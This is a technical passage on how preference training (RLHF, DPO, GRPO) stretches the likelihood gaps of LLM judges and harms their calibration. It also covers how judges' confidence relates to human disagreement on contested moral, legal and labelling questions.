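Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. Padding can make an answer worse as well as longer, and shortening it can remove something useful. Length may also be a fair sign of quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of the human comparisons. Testing both longer and shorter versions therefore helps, as does having a few people check that the edit hasn't changed which answer is better. The test also covers only the features someone thought to change. Others can be found by taking the judge's most confident errors on labelled pairs and checking what the answers it wrongly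 preferred have in common.

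## What preference training does to the gap

Almost every judge in the preceding sections is a chat model, which developers build in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains the base model to imitate example answers to requests. Preference training usually follows, and makes the model more likely to write responses that people rated highly. This stage can widen a gap from 0.4 nats to 4 nats without any new information about which answer is better.

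### Why predicting text favours calibrated probabilities

The penalty in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, and the text continues with "A" after 70% of them and with "B" after the other 30%. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p)$$

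The penalty is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. It is lowest at exactly $p = 0.7$, because an overconfident model gets a large penalty each time B turns up.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule such as "wherever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its penalty. Because such rules are simple, it is reasonable to assume that a model trained on enough text should already have learned any that help. The argument also requires the model to have some estimate of how likely it is to give an answer before it starts writing. This is easy for a one-letter verdict, where the next-token probability is the estimate, but hard for a long chain of reasoning. In the paper's tests, base models that reasoned their way through maths problems were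 poorly calibrated because they were underconfident.

This argument applies only to text like the training text. A base model that puts 70% on "acceptable" for a moral question is predicting how such a text would continue, which may not match what people think or what is right. Calibration also depends on the question's format. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it could see the lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made its calibration much worse. When the model was asked whether its own answers were true, with no worked examples in the prompt, its probabilities typically stayed near 50%.

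### Why maximising reward does not

Now suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one on the same 70/30 questions. Its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which keeps rising until $p = 1$. This is Wagner and Abend's coin-toss argument from the first section, turned into a training incentive.

Developers normally hold the model back. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they first train a reward model on people's choices between responses. They then adjust the chat model to earn high rewards, with a charge for drifting away from the model it started as. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the standard objective:

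$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ its reward, $\pi$ the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, usually the instruction-tuned one. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more.

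To find the best solution, write the objective as a sum over responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can only raise one by lowering another. At the optimum no such transfer helps, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives

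$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \text{constant}$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm for answers A and B and subtracting removes $Z$:

$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{old}} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the reference model's gap between them is zero. Most reward models use the logistic formula from the section on human labels, known as the Bradley–Terry model, so a perfectly fitted one scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. The table shows the gap after training for this pair and for one that split annotators 80/20.

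| $\beta$ | 60/40 pair: gap in nats | Probability of A | 80/20 pair: gap in nats | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 60% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 69% | 2.77 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 2.03 | 88% | 6.93 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 98.3% | 13.86 | 99.9999% |

With $\beta = 1$ the model reproduces the split among the annotators, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it assigns 98.3% probability to an answer that 40% of them rejected. The annotators' votes and the reward model are the same in every row, so the extra confidence comes from a training setting, not new evidence. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect as halving $\beta$.

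The ranking stays the same in this example, since the 80/20 pair has the wider gap in every row. That depends on the reference model having started with no gap on either pair. Suppose it favoured the right answer to a factual question by 2 nats, and the reward model scores the two answers equally. At $\beta = 0.1$ that gap stays at 2 nats, or 88% for the right answer, while the gap on the 60/40 pair grows from zero to 4.05 nats. The trained model is now more confident about a mild preference than about a fact, which reverses the order of the two gaps. The new order may be better if the rewards track correctness more closely than the reference model did.

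### From trained responses to verdict tokens

The formula describes the responses that earned rewards during training. For a chat model, those are mostly replies to users, so the formula predicts how much more likely the model becomes to write one reply than another. A user who later asks the model to compare two replies and answer "A" or "B" is measuring the probability of a different response to a different prompt, and training may never have rewarded that response.

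The same weights produce both responses, so some of the stretching probably carries over to the verdict token, but how much would have to be measured. The formula does apply directly to a judge whose developers rewarded its verdicts, although real training stops short of the optimum.

### How DPO can push the gap further

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the chat model on pairs of responses. If $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, it minimises

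$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and both gaps are in favour of the preferred response. If the data contain the same pair many times with the labels split 60/40, the average loss is lowest when $\beta(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}) = 0.405$. This is the same result as for RLHF.

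If each pair appears with only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.69 before training, 0.31 once the gap has widened by 10 nats and 0.007 once it has widened by 50. The 40% who would have chosen the other response don't appear in the data for that pair.

In practice, the gap is limited because training ends and because pairs resemble one another. A network that treats similar pairs alike will encounter conflicting labels and settle on an intermediate gap, but one that memorises each pair will not. An RLHF reward model learns from the same kind of labels and can overshoot in the same way, but once its rewards are fixed, the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the chat model's gap finite.

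Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for when a model gives the preferred response a probability higher than the fraction of people who preferred it. They argue that the collapse spreads to pairs outside the training data, and from there to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. This is plausible, but their evidence for the spread is the overconfidence itself, which could have other causes.

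### Calibration before and after preference training

In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless had badly miscalibrated probabilities. Dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This shrinks a gap of 5 nats to 2, which lowers the probability of the favored answer from 99.3% to 88%.

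Since one temperature worked for all three evaluations, RLHF had probably stretched the gaps by a similar factor in each. The formula predicts a uniform stretch when the reference model and the reward model agree. If $g_{\text{old}}$ equals $r_A - r_B$ on every pair, each gap grows by a factor of $1 + 1/\beta$. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct.

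OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a separate collection of exams, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence far more than its knowledge.

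The figure of 0.074 isn't directly comparable with the ECEs of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier sections, because OpenAI scored the probabilities of all four options, while most studies score only the option the model chose. If a model overrates its chosen option by 15 points, it must underrate the other three by a total of 15 points, so the average error over the four is 7.5 points. By the usual measure, GPT-4's ECE may have been around 0.15. OpenAI also disclosed almost nothing about its training method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any earlier instruction tuning.

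Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested instruction tuning and RLHF separately and found that the harm to calibration came from instruction tuning. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B for three passes over a set of example answers. Alpaca, a set written by an OpenAI model, hurt calibration more than OpenAssistant, a more varied set written by volunteers. They then ran RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model, and its ECE did not increase significantly further on any of three tasks, even after three rounds.

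Instruction tuning harmed calibration even though it uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. That penalty favours calibration only on the text the model is fitting, and a small, repetitive set of synthetic answers is not much like an exam. The harm grew with each pass over the data, and it was much smaller when Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage too, which may be part of the reason RLHF looked harmless.

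Nakkiran and colleagues tested the effect of DPO by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer, so this result is about the spread of a model's answers, not the probability of the verdict token.

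### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues tried to repair the calibration of preference-trained models. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The loss is again the logarithmic penalty, so training now penalizes confident mistakes on the kind of output whose probability the user will read. The table compares this method with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number fitted on labelled data. All the figures are ECEs. The new questions came from the same three exams as the training questions, and the new exam was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

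| Model | New questions: untreated | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New exam: untreated | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

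Fine-tuning cut the ECE from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7% on the familiar exams, with slightly higher accuracy. It didn't noticeably undo the preference training. When GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models' replies with the originals', the fine-tuned models won between 46% and 62% of the time. On the new exam, fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling was less consistent. The two tied on Llama, temperature scaling did better on Vicuna, and fine-tuning did much better on Olmo.

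The starting figures of 14% to 20% aren't typical of chat models, because Xiao and colleagues chose these four partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration was decent. They list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If that was its only fine-tuning, Vicuna's overconfidence came from instruction tuning, as Zhu and colleagues would predict.

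They also trained the model on a calibration penalty alone, without rewarding correct answers. It fell back to random guessing, with an ECE close to zero and an accuracy of 25%. So anyone who retrains a judge to lower its ECE should also check its accuracy and AUROC.

### Rewards for verifiable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method, uses a program to check answers, so it doesn't need a reward model. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

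*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that overconfidence is built into this kind of training. Its proof concludes that, without a term that rewards variety, the optimum puts all the probability on one correct response. That is slightly too strong, since any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward. The difference doesn't matter for a two-way verdict, because only one letter is correct and the reward is highest when the model gives it 100% probability.

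Even with a penalty for drifting from the original model, preference training can make a model nearly certain on both easy and hard problems. A right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one regardless of difficulty, so at $\beta = 0.1$ training adds 10 nats to the gap between them. Gaps of 0.5 and 3 nats, which give the right answer a 62% and 95% chance of being chosen over the wrong one, become 10.5 and 13 nats, which both give it a chance above 99.99%.

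Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems with GRPO. On one contest, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.263. AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.749. (These are averages of the five individual results. The paper's summary row gives a final ECE of 0.248 and a starting AUROC of 0.796, which don't match them.)

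The model became more confident even though its ECE fell. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Accuracy rose by 11 points and ECE fell by only 5, so average confidence must have risen by about 6. AUROC better measures whether the gap still identifies errors, and it fell slightly on four of the five benchmarks.

Adding a calibration penalty to the reward can reduce accuracy. With one such method, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths contest, was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident and its confidence is at all informative, because the most direct way to be right more often is to put more probability on responses the model already favours. They instead have the model write down its confidence after answering, and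 reward that number separately. This brought the ECE to 0.128 and kept accuracy at about the level of plain GRPO. The method improves the stated confidence but isn't designed to fix the likelihood gap.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ran the experiment closest to a judge's situation. They trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, GRPO and DPO. The data covered seven tasks, including news classification, trivia and school maths. For classification, they used the probabilities of the permitted labels. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data included those yes-or-no questions, so here the rewards did act on verdict tokens.

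| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO left the gap about as informative as before, and the small fall in ECE matches the gain in accuracy. DPO made the gap slightly less informative. Only supervised fine-tuning improved both ECE and AUROC by a lot, and changing the temperature could not have produced the gain in AUROC. As in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the model trained on the same tasks it was later tested on, which favours supervised fine-tuning. For the maths and trivia questions, it trained on its own correct solutions. When it trained on the maths dataset's original solutions instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

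Xie and colleagues also had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 only increased the share of questions it looked up from 21.5% to 30.6%, because few of its probabilities lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, raising it from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. Most of this difference is in how the probabilities are scaled, since both models gained about 8 points of accuracy when they looked up about a fifth of the questions. A user of the original model could have set the threshold in nats, where the values are further apart.

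### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because they start from different models. The table leaves out the repair methods.

| Study | Starting model | Further training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, pretrained only | All post-training | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, already tuned on Alpaca | RLHF with LoRA | – | No clear change |
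| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, already a chat model | GRPO on maths | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, already a chat model | GRPO on seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.135 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, already a chat model | DPO on seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.117 |

Post-training can make a well-calibrated base model much less calibrated, and much of that loss has already happened by the time a chat model enters an experiment. Qwen3's original training, for example, had already ended with GRPO, according to Xie and colleagues. So even if an experiment finds that more reinforcement learning did little harm to calibration, post-training as a whole may have done a great deal.

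The tasks also differ. OpenAI measured the model's confidence in an answer letter given straight after the question, whereas Ma and colleagues had their model reason through contest maths, where even base models lose their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. A model checking its own solutions may therefore look more overconfident than one judging two answers in a user's message.

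Training with a logarithmic penalty tends to calibrate a model on the kind of examples it trains on. It restored calibration when the examples came from the target tasks but damaged it when they came from a narrow set of chats. Reward training has no such tendency with either kind of example, and how far it stretches the gap depends on the scale of the rewards, the length of training and $\beta$. Developers seldom publish all of these, so a judge's calibration is hard to predict from the name of its training method. Xie and colleagues measured two finished chat models on the same four classification tasks, and the average ECE was 0.04 for GLM-4 9B and 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B.

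All of these experiments used questions with an answer key. For judgments of preference, the formula gives a reason to expect inflated gaps, and the judges tested earlier were mostly overconfident. But those tests didn't include matching base models, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence came from preference training.

### What one temperature can undo

Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, so it can undo a change that multiplied every gap by the same number. The change was of this kind in the 60/40 example, and approximately so in the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues recalibrated. With only two answers, though, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the gaps, so it can't raise AUROC or recover information that training destroyed.

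A single temperature also can't correct uneven stretching. Suppose that before training, a judge had a gap of 1 nat (73% confidence) on certain maths pairs and certain chat pairs, and was right on 73% of each. Training then stretches the maths gaps to 4 nats and the chat gaps to 1.5. A temperature of 2.5 reduces them to 1.6 and 0.6 nats, or 83% and 65%. Average confidence is about right again at 74%, but the judge is still overconfident on maths and is now underconfident on chat. It also appears more reliable on maths than on chat, although it is still right on 73% of each.

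*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) assumes in its theory that post-training gives each item its own scale between margin and correctness. Such uneven stretching would also explain why temperature scaling did so little for Olmo 2 on the new exam. To address the limits of a single temperature, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits the calibration settings together with changes to the model itself.

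Preference training may also shift the gap by a constant amount. If it has made a model quicker to disapprove, it may add 2 nats in favour of "unacceptable" on every moral question. An act that the model would have called acceptable by 1 nat is then called unacceptable by 1 nat. Dividing the gap by a temperature above 1 moves the model's probability towards 50% but doesn't change which answer it favours. Subtracting the 2 nats corrects the shift, but estimating that number requires labelled examples of both acceptable and unacceptable acts.

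When a judge's base model is public, its user can check how preference training has damaged the gap by running the same labelled pairs through both models. The prompt should include a few worked examples so that the base model answers in the right format. If the chat model has a higher ECE but a similar AUROC, the damage is probably mostly to the gap's scale, and temperature scaling is worth trying. If AUROC has fallen, the judge needs retraining or a different source of confidence. The user should compare the models separately on each type of question, since pooling the types can hide uneven stretching.

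## Contested questions and value judgments

The tests in the earlier sections mark each verdict as right or wrong, which works for a maths problem but not for the many questions on which informed people disagree. In one scenario from the MoralChoice survey, for example, your terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks you to help her die. A judge can still produce a gap of 5 nats in favour of refusing, but nobody can say whether that gap is too wide without first deciding what it should match.

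### Three possible targets

Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A and 45% prefer B, and a judge gives A a probability of 99%, which is a log-likelihood gap of 4.6 nats between the two answers.

If the target is the majority view, the judge has picked the right answer, but whether 99% is the right confidence depends on how many people vote. If five people drawn at random label the question, A wins only 59% of the time. With 101 people it wins about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 people 99.9%. The judge's 99% is therefore slightly too low for a large survey and far too high for a typical dataset with three to five annotators per item. Under this target, a wide gap should mean that the majority is very unlikely to favor the other answer, but it gives little information about the size of the majority.

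If the target is the distribution of views, the right gap is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.2 nats, and the judge's probability for A is 44 percentage points too high.

The target could also be a moral truth that the majority may miss. In many societies most people once accepted slavery, and a judge that matched their opinions perfectly would have accepted it too. If there are moral truths, the gap would have to track how strong the reasons for an answer are, so it could rightly be wide even on a question that splits people evenly. But contested moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can compute an ECE or an AUROC against this target. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral truths exist.

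Majority opinion may be weak evidence of moral truth. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if every voter independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right 99.9% of the time. But people's moral views are far from independent, because people share upbringings, religions and news sources, so a thousand votes may carry no more information than a handful. And if the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. The remaining checks are indirect. For example, a judge whose moral verdicts shift after an irrelevant story about a smelly man at a train station is probably not tracking moral truth. A judge that passes such checks may still have consistent but mistaken values.

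### Why people disagree

Which target makes sense also depends on why annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studied two datasets in which several people evaluated the same pairs of chatbot answers. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one saw more than a slight difference. The researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, allowing several per pair.

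| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

When annotators disagree about an answer that contains an error, some of them have probably missed it or thought it unimportant. There may well be a correct verdict, and a wide likelihood gap in its favour would be fine. When they disagree about length or taste, there is usually no correct verdict, so the natural target for the model's likelihoods is the split among annotators. People may also disagree because a request is ambiguous. If someone writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reader expects a description and another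 expects a command prompt. This disagreement would largely disappear if the user explained what they wanted.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three PhD students, all working from the same instructions. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the students, and between the students and the models. So it is worth checking whether a question was clear before treating disagreement over it as a clash of values.

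### Confident verdicts on divided questions

A reward model whose scores reflected disagreement would score two answers further apart when people agree than when they don't. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models do this only weakly. One of their models, trained on the average of the annotators' scores on a five-point scale, scored the answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. Among the divided pairs, the gap was slightly larger, at 1.34 points, when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, gave its favoured answer an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie.

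Training another model on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label made it less confident overall, but no better at separating agreed pairs from ties. Its average probability fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties.

Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges also pick a clear winner when people disagree. When developers use such a judge to compare chatbots, it can penalize a sensible policy. A chatbot that asks what an ambiguous request means, or refuses a borderline one, loses to a chatbot that simply answers, even though people are divided about which response is better.

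The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on such dilemmas. Like most people, the models broadly preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their choices were more uncompromising. This is good evidence that the proportions of a model's choices won't match those of people, but weaker evidence about the likelihood gap in any single dilemma, because a model that only slightly favours the larger group each time can still choose it nearly every time.

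Reasoning could in principle help, since it lets a model consider how different people would see the question. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. It compared DeepSeek-R1 models (January 2025), which learned to reason by being rewarded for verifiable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The table shows how often the option named first did better in matched comparisons. Contested items are those where at least two annotators, making up between a third and a half of the item's annotators, rejected the majority label.

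| Comparison | Matching the split, random items | Matching the split, contested items | Predicting the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model over chat model | 62% | 18% | 36% |
| Chat model with reasoning over chat model without | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| Asking for the share over sampling labels | 92.5% | 98.3% | 28.3% |

The reasoning models did slightly better on random items and much worse on contested ones. This is probably because people mostly agree on random items, so extreme probabilities cause little error there. Making the reasoning models think for longer didn't help them significantly on contested items. But step-by-step reasoning did help the ordinary chat models, so the problem is probably training on questions with a single right answer rather than reasoning itself.

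The bottom row is the most useful for measuring a gap. The researchers asked either for the share of annotators who would apply a label, or for the most likely label ten times, counting the answers. Asking for the share almost always matched the annotators' split better, while counting labels was usually better at predicting the majority. This is what Wagner and Abend's coin-toss argument predicts for a prompt that asks for the most likely label. The same applies to the gap between two verdict tokens, because a prompt to choose the better answer doesn't tell the model to report how many people would disagree.

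### Evidence that models register disagreement

Other studies found that models are less certain about questions on which people are also less certain. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models their MoralChoice survey. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as the request for help to die. Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some had clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, and GPT-4, two early versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed especially strongly with one another. That agreement is hard to interpret because training on similar text and feedback may give models the same opinions.

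Uncertainty in such a survey can have two sources. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, combining three wordings with both orders of the actions, and estimated the probability of each action from repeated answers. Let $p_z$ be the model's probabilities under form $z$ and $\bar p$ their average over all $n$ forms. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_z D_{\text{KL}}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

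The entropy of a model's average answer across several forms of a question is the sum of its average uncertainty within each form and a measure of how much its answer changes between forms. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 99% under three forms and 1% under the other three. The average is 50% and the entropy is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two options. But only 0.06 nats of that is uncertainty within a form, and the other 0.64 comes from differences between forms. Another model could give 50% under every form and have the same total entropy, but only this second model's probabilities reflect the difficulty of the question. Scherrer and colleagues found that wording explained why some models were uncertain even in clear scenarios, so it is worth calculating both parts before treating a small average gap as a sign of moral uncertainty.

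MoralChoice sorts scenarios into only two groups, so it can show that a model's doubt rises with ambiguity but not whether it rises in step with human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) made a finer comparison by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B for the probability that each of 3,575 news sentences was factual, mixed or an expression of the writer's opinion. Five people had labelled every sentence. For all three models, when a sentence was classed as factual or as opinion, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of people choosing the same label. There was no such trend for sentences classed as mixed, where a warning would presumably be most useful.

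They also sorted the sentences by how concentrated a model's probabilities were and measured how much the annotators agreed at each level. Agreement rose with concentration for Luna and Sonnet 5, but less strongly and less regularly for Qwen3. On a second dataset, of possible hate speech, the pattern was uneven for all three models, although people agreed most on the comments about which a model was most certain. The models wrote out these probabilities with reasoning switched off. The results are good evidence that models have some information about human disagreement, but weaker evidence that the gap between verdict tokens contains that information.

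Legal questions give similar results. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with legal training read 220 opinions of US Supreme Court justices and answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each, such as whether it leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. Ten models from 2026 answered the same questions. The possible answers were either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers.

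Part of this pattern may simply reflect agreement with an annotator. With three options, all three annotators can differ only if one of them chose "Unknown/Hard to Say", so a model that also chose it agreed with that person. Still, the result suggests that an explicit option for doubt can reveal hesitation that a forced choice would hide. For most of the models, the most common mismatch with an annotator was that the model declined to choose while the person picked a side. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 most often differed from an annotator by picking the opposite side.

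The relationship is much weaker for emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four models each label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing one of 28 categories each time, and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the annotators'. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24. The annotators' spread is a noisy measure, since only three to five people labelled each comment. But a small model fine-tuned on similar comments reached 0.47, so the general models were missing a lot of available information. The four general models did best on emotions that people name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones that readers have to infer, such as realization and approval.

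Some of the difference from Wang and Li's results probably comes from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Inoshita and colleagues sampled labels from the model and counted them. Ni and colleagues found that shares stated by the model ranked items by human disagreement better than counting did in 95% of comparisons. The tasks also differ, since 28 emotions leave far more room for confusion than three kinds of news sentence.

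### Right order, wrong size

The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile if we separate the order of the gaps from their size. Ni and colleagues use two measures for this reason. The first is the correlation between the variance of annotators' votes and the variance implied by the model's probabilities, which tests whether the model is more uncertain where people are more divided. If a share $p$ of annotators apply a label, the variance of their votes is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an even split. The second measure is the average distance between the model's probability and the human share.

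In their example, 40% of people apply a label to one text and 50% apply it to another, while a model predicts 10% and 20%. The model correctly ranks the second text as more divisive, so its correlation with people is perfect. But its predictions are 30 points too low for both texts, which makes two nearly even splits look like clear majorities. The correlation can also miss a worse error, predicting the wrong majority, because a prediction of 80% has the same variance as a human share of 20%.

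Preference training can turn a 60/40 preference into a probability of 98% without changing the order of the gaps. This is one reason to expect gaps that are in the right order but too wide.

Models differ greatly in how extreme their probabilities are. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its favoured label a probability of at least 95% for 88% of 2,974 comments about possible hate speech, compared with 52% for Qwen3 32B and only 6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Human disagreement can't explain these differences, because the comments and annotators were the same for every model. A user who took 95% to mean "almost everyone agrees" would infer consensus on most of the comments from GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities, but on very few from Claude Sonnet 5's.

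Extreme probabilities also contain less information about how annotators split. Wang and Li compared the annotators' votes with each model's probabilities, and then with all the probability placed on the model's favoured label. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On the hate speech comments, using the actual probabilities reduced the divergence from 0.293 to 0.268 for Luna and from 0.232 to 0.178 for Sonnet 5. The reduction was smaller for Luna, as expected for a model whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

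A narrow gap is also ambiguous. The judge may predict that people will split, or it may be unable to predict which answer they will prefer. An obscure technical question on which all experts agree can therefore produce the same narrow gap as a question about euthanasia. Asking the judge separately what share of people would choose each answer helps distinguish the two cases. If its estimate is 50%, the item is probably contested, but if it is 95%, the narrow gap has another cause, perhaps the wording or the judge's knowledge. Xu's fact-checking judges, for example, often identified the evidence as two-sided when asked about it separately.

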